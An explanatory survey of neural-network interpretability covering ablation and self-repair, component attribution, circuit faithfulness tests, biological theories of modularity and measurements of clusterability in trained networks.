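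The result for GPT-2's name movers is harder to explain away. Normalisation multiplies both names' logits by the same factor, and a factor close to 1 could not restore the gap between them after the heads mainly responsible for it were removed. Reduced erasure plays some part, because GPT-2 also has heads that lower the logits of names already copied, and later work traced some of the backup behaviour to these. But Rushing and Nanda report other signs that the backup heads take over the name movers' role. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names even in the intact model. They also began to move names when researchers replaced their input with the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This replacement is itself a large ablation, equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, but it suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal.

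A possible explanation is that each layer adds some of what is still missing from the answer built up in the stream. A name mover would then remove the signal that a name is missing, and without the name mover the signal would reach a later head that responds to it. Some heads do weaken their output when a researcher adds that same output to their input. But heads that carry out basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, and Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative.

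Erasure is also a normal part of how many models run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream without any ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layters tended to add opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If the two vectors are equally long, this means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

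The pattern was absent early in training and emerged during pretraining, so it is learned rather than built into the architecture. Patrawala and colleagues also report, based on interventions, that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the size of the preceding layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in one of these models should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which the formula would count as self-repair. But the pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

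Self-repair makes ablation less precise, but ablation is still useful for most purposes. Rushing and Nanda note that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error seldom changes which ones a researcher judges important. The exceptions are narrow tasks like the one with names, where compensation can be nearly complete. They advise either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation. Both precautions remove artefacts but leave real backups in place.

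### Predicting new ablations

If parts interact, a researcher can ablate many of them at once and look for a formula that predicts the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call the simplest version component attribution. For one input, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the network's components, set their weights to zero, and record the output.
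2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that gives every component a score, so that the sum of the scores of the surviving components, plus a constant, comes as close as possible to the recorded outputs.
4. Use the scores to predict the output for subsets that were not in the data, and compare the predictions with real ablations.

The output is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,306 filters and 50,000 random subsets, predicted and measured outputs had an average correlation of 0.74. This fell only to 0.68 when the test removed 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.65. Adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave 0.34, the best of the alternatives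 tested. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, roughly 42% for 0.65 and 12% for 0.34.

A linear model can do this well only if most combinations of filters have roughly additive effects. It still fails on the duplicate neurons. If researchers remove a random 5% of the components at a time, A's absence matters only in the 5% of cases where B is missing too, so the regression gives each neuron a score of about 0.05. It then predicts that about 90% of the behaviour will survive the loss of both, when none will. If researchers removed half of the components at a time, the scores would be ½, the same as the Shapley values. A component's score therefore depends on the share of the network removed at a time, and redundant parts get low scores when that share is small.

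The scores were still accurate enough to guide edits. Shah and colleagues compared each component's average score on examples where they wanted to change the model's behavior with its average on other examples, then ablated the components with the largest differences.

| Goal | Components ablated | Accuracy on the target before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% |
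| Improve the worst-served group in a set of bird images | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% |
| Improve the worst-served group in a set of celebrity faces | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger that makes images look like "airplane" | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% |

The edits mostly left other behaviour unchanged, though the one for faces lowered overall accuracy by 5%. In another test, ablating three filters corrected the network's misclassification of one photograph of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. The same method could fix each of the other errors in the ImageNet validation set individually, with a median accuracy loss of at most 0.2%. Shah and colleagues use the edits to test whether the scores are useful, and do not recommend ablation as the best way to edit a network. The scores did well on this test, often with only a few dozen examples.

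### Scoring a circuit by what remains

Research on circuits turns the experiment around. The researcher ablates everything *outside* a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit can still do the task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task. Faithfulness is usually scored as

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit alone) / (logit difference of the full model)

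Their circuit scored 87%. A high score means the circuit is sufficient, but not that it includes everything the model uses. With the duplicate neurons, a circuit containing only A would score 100%.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit is complete, removing any set of its parts should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The circuit containing only A fails this test, because without A the circuit does nothing while the full model still works through B. A circuit of 26 heads has too many sets of parts to check them all, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search to make the circuit fail. The circuit passed with the first two kinds of set, but with the third, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The sets responsible mixed heads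 from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so some of the mechanism remained unexplained.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, missed the full model's logit difference by 0.1 instead of 0.46. It would be the better explanation by faithfulness alone, but it did much worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

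Understanding the circuit did lead to one successful prediction. The circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%, whereas it was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the already repeated name again. They concede that someone could have thought of adding such a sentence without knowing the circuit.

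### How the test changes the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the test of the name circuit:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
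| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specified positions | lower |
| Replace values with those from one other prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average | higher |
| Score each prompt separately, then average the scores | much higher |

The first change matters because a circuit specifies connections as well as parts. Suppose head 1 is claimed to feed head 2, which feeds the output. If the researcher ablates only the other heads, head 1 can still affect the output directly, through a connection that the circuit doesn't include. Ablating edges removes that connection and so tests the circuit as proposed. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does.

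The last change can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. In the real data, some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average even if it matches the model on few prompts.

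The most extreme result came from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a prompt about another athlete, its accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement values supported a wrong answer. Ablating the *whole* model gave about 33% with average values and 0% with the other athlete's values. The circuit's 0% is therefore evidence that it cannot overcome misleading information from the rest of the model, which is much harder than recalling a fact when the rest is uninformative. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the recall happens, so the result does not refute them.

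Even when the algorithm is known, the correct circuit, and therefore a search method's score, can depend on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined small transformers compiled from written programs, so the algorithm was known. In one transformer, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier work had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and concluded that three search methods were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and had all three methods search over edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

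Benchmarks have since dealt with part of this problem by testing every circuit in the same way. MIB tests each proposed circuit with counterfactual values, so a difference in scores reflects the circuits, not the test procedure. It also includes one model with a known circuit, which provides a further check. The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained could provide more known circuits, in models that learned them instead of having them written in.

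A fixed procedure makes scores comparable, but faithfulness scores still don't reveal redundancy. A circuit that includes only one of two duplicate parts gets a perfect score on any test that measures only whether the circuit can do the task alone. To find the missing duplicate, a researcher also has to remove the circuit from the intact model and check whether the behaviour survives.

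## Modularity as systems biology defines and explains it

Redundancy and compensation are hard to work out when any part of a network might interact with any other. They would be easier to work out if the network divided into modules, groups of parts that interact mostly with one another. Biologists have found modules at every scale from proteins to food webs, but they disagree about why evolution produces them. Some AI researchers have used their explanations to predict whether trained neural networks should be modular too.

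### What counts as a module

Most biologists agree that living things are modular, but Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) point out in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* that they use many different definitions. Four common kinds of module are:

- structural: a group of nodes in a network with more connections to one another than to the rest, such as proteins that mostly bind to each other
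- functional: a set of features that together perform one physiological task, such as digestion
- developmental: a part of the embryo that takes shape largely on its own, or a signalling pathway that works independently
- evolutionary: a set of traits that vary together, and fairly independently of other traits

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives practical examples in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019). Biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits to make it follow a different chemical, and turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes.

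The boundaries of a module can change over time. Matching parts of the forelimbs and hindlimbs usually vary together in mammals, but they do not in bats, whose forelimbs have become wings.

### The score Q

Structural modularity is the easiest kind to measure. The most common measure, Q, compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. NetworkX's *modularity*, a documentation page for a network-analysis library, gives it in this form, with its adjustable setting at the usual value of 1:

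Q = Σ [L/m − (k/2m)²]

The sum covers every module. The network has m edges. For each module, L is the number of edges inside it, and k is the number of edge ends at its nodes. The term (k/2m)² is roughly the share of the network's edges that would fall inside the module if all edge ends were paired at random.

Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The network has seven edges, and each triangle contains three of them. In each triangle, two nodes have two edges and one node has three, so k = 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q is 0.357. Other ways of dividing the same network score lower:

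| Division | Share of edges inside modules | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| Two nodes of one triangle, and the other four nodes | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| One module containing everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Six modules of one node each | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

A network's modularity is the highest Q of any of its divisions. Larger networks have too many divisions to check, so researchers use an approximate search. This search can usually find a division with a positive Q even in a random network, so a network's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of random networks.

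Q can also miss functional structure. In the XOR network, every hidden neuron connects to both inputs and to the output, and no division scores above 0, even though the hidden layer can be described exactly in terms of two separate functions, OR and AND. Conversely, Q can indicate functional structure that isn't there, because it counts a connection even if another one always cancels its effect.

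### Why modularity needs explaining

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the advantage of modules with Herbert Simon's 1962 parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each watch has about 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer the phone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing as each part is added, Tempus completes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora completes nine out of ten units. Similarly, evolution can improve one module without undoing progress elsewhere.

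This is a long-run advantage, but natural selection acts on how well organisms do now. Modular designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, and Lorenz and colleagues note that the best design for a task is often not modular. Simulations confirm that modularity does not evolve easily. A genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution by repeatedly copying the best designs in a population with random changes, usually produces non-modular networks when the goal is fixed.

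### Modularly varying goals

One influential explanation of modularity is that environments keep changing, but each new problem combines the same sub-problems in a different way. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this idea, known as modularly varying goals, in 2005 by evolving logic circuits and switching the goal every 20 generations. One goal might be to check that exactly one of x and y is 1 *and* exactly one of z and w is 1, and the next might replace that *and* with *or*.

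Under a fixed goal, the circuits did not become modular, and those that began modular soon lost their modularity. Under switching goals, they evolved a module for each shared sub-goal, so each switch required rewiring only the connections between modules. They also reached a given level of performance faster than under a fixed goal. Random changes of goal did not produce modules.

Kashtan and Alon reported similar results for small neural networks whose input was a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high. The networks had to detect certain patterns in the left and right halves. The goal alternated between reporting whether *both* halves contained a pattern and whether *either* did.

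Modules could help by reducing the number of values that have to change. If a new goal affects only a module with a tenth of the network's parameters, evolution has a tenth as many to adjust. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied the process in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. In that model, a matrix A of connection strengths turns inputs V into outputs, and its fitness is

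F = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

where F₀ is a constant, U holds the desired outputs, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and ε sets a cost for strong connections.

A system with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. Goal 1 is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The shared sub-goal is for each output to copy its own input.

| | Modular solution | Mixed solution |
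|---|---|---|
| Strength of each output's connection to its own input | 1 | ½ |
| Strength of each output's connection to the other input | 0 | ½ |
| Achieves goal 1 | yes | yes |
| Achieves goal 2 | yes | no |
| Sum of squared strengths | 2 | 1 |

If goal 1 never changes and ε is small, selection favours something very close to the mixed solution, because that solution has the lower cost. If the goals alternate quickly, the modular solution has the advantage, because only it achieves both goals. It loses that advantage once the goals stop alternating, as it did in the simulations.

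Evidence from living things is less clear. Wentworth argues that animals' food and terrain change more or less independently, and that animals have separate systems for digestion and movement. Ribosomes, which build proteins, have done much the same job throughout evolution, and most of their parts have no obvious separate function. However, Wentworth is summarising a chapter of Alon's own textbook, and grants that this evidence is only qualitative.

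Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) found in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that bacteria from more variable environments had more modular metabolic networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questioned this conclusion. In the simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. Those targets may not have shared sub-goals as Kashtan and Alon's did.

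### Connection costs

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) raised a different objection in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough to matter, but connections always take resources to build, maintain and use. Clune and colleagues therefore tested whether selection for wiring that takes fewer resources could produce modules as a side effect while the goal stayed the same.

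The experiment used an eight-pixel retina task like the one from 2005, but the goal was always to detect a pattern on both sides. Each network was tested on all 256 possible images. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Cost counted in selection only 25% of the time, so that performance mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs, each with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations. The first four rows of the table describe the best networks from these runs.

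| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node solving each side's sub-problem perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

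The last two rows come from further runs that started with networks that already performed perfectly, so a better starting score does not explain the difference in speed. In the condition with a cost, the cost still applied after the switch.

Clune and colleagues suggest that the extra demand improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer values to optimise. They also mapped the best networks they could find at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout the map, including where connection cost was high and modularity was low, so selection for performance alone would not drive evolution out of those regions. Among perfect networks below a certain connection cost, those with lower costs tended to be more modular.

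The result was similar when they measured cost by counting connections instead of by their length. It also held when they shuffled the positions of the inputs, so that the two halves of the retina were no longer physically separate. Simply making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them did not produce modular networks. Another research group later found that connection costs produced modularity in evolved computer-chip designs.

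But a connection cost does not guarantee useful modules. In 44% of the runs with a cost, the best division into two modules failed to separate the left and right inputs. A connection cost also increased Q on a task with no natural parts, detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. A high Q can therefore be a by-product of low connection costs, and does not by itself show that each module has its own task.

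Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity in nature. Bacteria are modular, but their signalling molecules take few resources to make, so connection costs seem to exert little selection pressure on them. Wentworth finds the explanation plausible for the human brain, where wiring takes a lot of resources. Clune and colleagues also say that the strongest evidence for selection on connection costs comes from nervous systems and blood vessels. They suggest less obvious costs in cells, such as the limited room for proteins to bind near a gene, but leave testing them to future work.

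Wentworth also argues that costs are an unlikely explanation for something as widespread as modularity, because they must be finely balanced against benefits. The simulations partly answer this, because the results were similar even when the program included cost every time. However, the program was designed to keep a range of compromises between performance and cost in the population, which makes the balance less delicate than it might be in nature.

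The two explanations are compatible. In simulations by Clune and colleagues, modularly varying goals also produced modular networks when the goals changed at a suitable rate. Combining varying goals with connection costs produced higher modularity than either did alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could create the first modules, which selection for adaptability could then strengthen.

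### Specialisation and other explanations

Modules might also evolve because one organism has to do several things at once. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that had to produce a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. Cells in different parts of an animal's body face a similar demand, since they share the same genes but activate them differently. When the two patterns overlap only partly, separate modules let evolution change one part without disrupting the rest. This explanation does not require goals to change back and forth, so it may suit the development of body parts better.

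A 2018 study, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, supports this account. Selecting for a second pattern raised the average normalised modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

Natural selection could also favour modularity directly. Rainey and Cooper proposed that bacteria with modular genomes can more easily use DNA from other bacteria, which gives them an immediate advantage if the new genes let them exploit an unoccupied niche.

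Other theories explain modularity without assuming that it gives an advantage. Duplicating genes can make a network more modular as a side effect, but Lorenz and colleagues object that this does not explain why modules persist when better non-modular designs exist. The type of mutation may also matter. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number produce modules when the task itself is modular, while mutations that add a random number do not. Multiplying a value near zero usually leaves it near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak.

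### An attempt to repeat the 2005 experiment

In 2022, a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment. The team hoped to find general conditions under which learned systems become modular. An AI system with a separate module for its goals, for instance, might be easier to inspect and control. Wentworth mentored the project, and McDougall (2022) lists its posts in *Selection Theorems*.

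The replication mostly failed. The networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not make them so. The team called its conclusion tentative because it had used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original study and had not tried the logic circuits. But if varying goals are a general cause of modularity, these details should not matter much.

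The researchers suspected that switching between the same two goals thousands of times had selected for tangled networks that happened to need very few changes for that particular switch. Modules should be more useful for new changes, so the team proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set with shared sub-goals, so that no goal comes up twice. They also considered a simpler possibility, that their program could not find modular solutions.

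Clune and colleagues' successful runs with varying goals make the fine-tuning explanation less likely to hold in general, and suggest that something specific to the team's setup was responsible. In June 2022 the team still had not reproduced the result, and it asked others to try the logic circuits.

A reader tried varying goals on a network trained by gradient descent instead of evolution. The network's input was two handwritten digits side by side. One version learned to add them, and another learned to calculate ax + by, where x and y are the digits and a and b changed during training. If separate modules process the two digits, replacing one digit should leave much of the network's activity unchanged. On average, the activations changed by 0.68 of their size in the first version and 0.55 in the second. This suggests a modest effect, but there were only about four runs of each version,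 and the experimenter found the measure unsatisfactory.

### From organisms to artificial networks

Wentworth's essay concludes that a system's modules evolve to match the modules in its environment. In a later comment, Wentworth extended this to machine learning and to learning in the brain. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The world has parts that vary more or less independently of one another.
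2. Selection in such a world favours systems with modules that correspond to those parts.
3. Training a neural network on data from the world is selection of this kind.
4. So trained networks should have modules that correspond to parts of the world, and people familiar with the world should be able to recognise them.

The first premise is plausible, but it is hard to define what makes a change in the world modular. The AI Safety Camp team proposed that two goals differ in a modular way if some network can switch from one to the other by changing only one module. A reader objected that this definition might cover almost any two goals. If a tenth of a large network's parameters are enough for either task, that tenth can be called a module and rewritten completely. The definition would need to exclude parameters that do nothing, and the team accepted the objection.

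The second premise relies heavily on modularly varying goals, and the evidence for them is mixed. Even the successful simulations used networks with at most a few dozen nodes, so they may be a poor guide to networks with billions of parameters.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Training usually has one fixed objective, such as predicting the next word, and Kashtan and Alon's networks did not become modular under a fixed goal. A defender could reply that the task still varies, because different texts require different combinations of skills. But the same weights have to handle all the texts, much as the same genes have to produce every kind of cell, so this variation is closer to specialisation than to varying goals.

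Standard training also doesn't penalise a network for each connection it has. Many engineers use weight decay, but that penalises the squares of the weights. In the example with two inputs and two outputs, the squared penalty under goal 1 is 1 for the mixed solution and 2 for the modular one, so it favours the mixed solution. A penalty on each connection would favour the modular solution, which has two connections rather than four. It would not reliably produce the right modules either, since two connections from the *same* input achieve goal 1 with the same penalty. Dropout might discourage a neuron from relying on many others that could disappear, or it might encourage extra connections as backups.

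These objections don't show that trained networks lack modularity, either. Ordinary training has neither varying goals nor a penalty on connections, but modularity may have other causes. Biologists have already proposed several, and gradient descent may introduce its own. The biological theories are more useful for suggesting how to make a network modular, for example by penalizing connections, than for predicting whether an ordinary one already is.

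## Whether trained networks are modular, and whether training can make them so

A trained network's modules, like those of living things, can be structural or functional. Structural modules are clusters of neurons defined by the network's weights, while functional modules are groups of neurons that specialise in something distinct, and a network might have one kind without the other.

### Measuring clusters in the weights

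Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, studied the structural question with a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut. They draw the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of an edge. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute weights linking two channels. The graph leaves out biases, activations and data. For a division of the neurons into groups,

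n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all the edge ends at its neurons. An edge inside the group has both ends there, so it counts twice. In the graph of two triangles joined by a single edge, each triangle has seven edge ends, one of which belongs to the joining edge. The n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7.

A low n-cut means the graph is clusterable. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group, which is 1/7 for the triangles. If there were 12 equal groups and connections ignored the grouping, about 11/12 of each group's connection strength would lead outside it, for an n-cut of about 11.

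A network has far too many possible divisions to check them all. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, an approximate method with four steps:

1. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A. A is the table of edge strengths between every pair of neurons, D has each neuron's total edge strength on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons mostly get similar numbers.
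3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in space.
4. Sort the points into k clusters with k-means, a procedure that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

For the two triangles and k = 2, the first eigenvector gives every node the same number. The second gives 1, 1 and 0.59 to the nodes of one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.59 to the nodes of the other, so the last step separates the triangles. The second eigenvalue is 0.20, but it would be 0 if no edge joined the triangles.

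Even the best division of a graph may not separate it into meaningful parts. In the XOR network, the best division into two groups puts h₂ with the output and h₁ with the inputs, because the −2 between h₂ and the output is the strongest weight. The n-cut is 6/7, close to the value of 1 expected by chance, and neither group performs a recognisable sub-task.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

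Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network, shuffled the weights within every layer of each copy, and clustered the copies the same way. A network is absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies.

Most experiments used 12 clusters. The simplest networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. After ordinary training, the researchers gradually pruned 90% of the weights while training continued, because Clune and colleagues had argued that pressure to have few connections may produce modules in living things. They also tested six pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with 100 shuffled copies of each.

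| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Strength leaving a cluster | The same in shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
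| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

(The last two columns are the n-cuts divided by 12.)

Every MLP trained without a penalty on its weights was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut, and dropout lowered it further and widened the gap between the trained networks and their shuffled copies. Each ImageNet model was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

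These results are compatible with the networks being hardly modular. In the pruned MNIST network, about three quarters of a typical cluster's connection strength still leads to other clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the first version of this research (2020), describes such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Comparison with shuffled copies is a very sensitive test, because a large network has so many weights that even a slight tendency to cluster stands out. ResNet-50 is the most extreme example. The n-cuts of its shuffled copies have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so a difference of 0.06 is highly significant statistically even though it is negligible in practice.

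ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have low n-cuts, but so do their shuffled copies. Their clusters must therefore come mostly from something that shuffling preserves, such as the architecture. Filan and colleagues think Inception's modular architecture explains its low n-cut.

Other networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout had an n-cut of 8.19, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.82. Pruned MNIST networks trained with a penalty on absolute weights had an n-cut of 10.06, against 2.72 for their shuffled copies. A penalty on squared weights sometimes disconnected a few neurons from the rest, which gave n-cuts near zero, so the researchers retrained those networks until this no longer happened. Results for 4, 7 and 10 clusters resembled those for 12, but with only two clusters none of the pruned MLPs was significantly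 clusterable.

### Where the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one dataset both digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were random, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should reward processing the two halves separately. After pruning, networks for the second task had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffled copies on average, compared with 0.11 for the first task. With pictures of clothing the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks for the second task were slightly less clusterable in absolute terms.

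The gap was wider on a task with more reusable parts. Networks that learned to calculate 512 polynomials, all built from the same nine terms, had an average n-cut of 8.01 after pruning, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. The researchers also expected a network to develop separate regions if half of its images were digits and half were vertical lines. That prediction failed, and the network's n-cut fell between those of networks trained on only one kind of image.

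Filan and colleagues' most revealing experiment trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. They conclude that clusters are a by-product of learning and do not arise automatically from the training procedure.

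In the experiment, the networks that memorised noise had an average n-cut of 8.75, about the same as the 8.88 for networks that learned digits. Random labels have no natural sub-tasks for modules to perform, so this degree of clusterability is not evidence that a network has divided its task into sensible parts.

### Testing what the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are functionally modular. They call a network locally specialized to the extent that identifiable parts of its computational graph perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Only a person can judge comprehensibility, so they looked for two signs that a computer can check.

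In an ideally modular network, every sub-task is necessary, a single group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing the group should therefore harm the network, a property Hod and colleagues call importance. They also expect the group's neurons to respond to related features of the input, and call this coherence.

They clustered the neurons in several image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activations. They then split every cluster by layer, because neurons at different depths represent different things, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To measure a group's importance, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy.

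They measured coherence in three ways. The first was the gap between the most and least affected classes after a group of neurons was removed, which should be wide if the group matters mainly for particular classes. The second was how strongly an image made by feature synthesis could activate the whole group, since neurons with related roles should be easier to activate together. The third was whether the network assigned that image to a single class with high confidence.

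For each group, they calculated 2x / (x + μ), where x is the group's score and μ is the average score of its random controls. A value of 1 means the group's score equals the control average. The table gives the averages of these values for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Fall in accuracy | Gap between classes | Response to synthesised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
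| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

The typical group was more important than a random one in two of these networks and less important in the other three. Hod and colleagues still count importance as a success, because removing a group did more damage than removing nearly any of its controls for unusually many groups. Suppose a network has 20 groups, and removing any one of five does more damage than removing any of its 19 controls. We would expect only one such group by chance. The average damage could still be lower than for random groups if removing any of the other 15 did almost nothing. The clustering would then have found a few parts worth studying, but it would not have divided the network into 20 useful modules.

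The clusters showed no sign of specializing in particular classes. In every network and with every clustering method, removing a cluster left a smaller gap in damage between classes than removing a random group did. Removing a typical VGG-16 cluster did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. If the clusters do have sub-tasks, they are probably ones that many classes share, such as detecting edges or textures.

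The synthesised images gave the best evidence of coherence. The highest average scores, 1.33 and 1.38, came from the CIFAR-10 network when Hod and colleagues clustered neurons by their activations. This is partly a result of clustering by activations, since neurons that tend to be active together should be easier to excite with one image. Clustering by weights avoids that problem, but its scores were closer to 1. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study, but it does not identify what any group does.

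### Clusters defined by inputs and by outputs

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs excite them or because they affect the output in the same way. Suppose that A and B both respond to wheels, but A raises the score for "bus" while B raises the score for "bicycle". A third neuron, C, responds to rows of windows and also raises the score for "bus". Researchers will group A with B if they compare inputs, but with C if they compare effects on the output.

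Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They trained 249 usable networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in eight ways. Four of the measures were based on the neurons' inputs, such as the covariance of their activations, and four on their effects on later layers, such as the sensitivity of the output to each neuron. For each measure, they found the clusters that maximised the modularity score Q.

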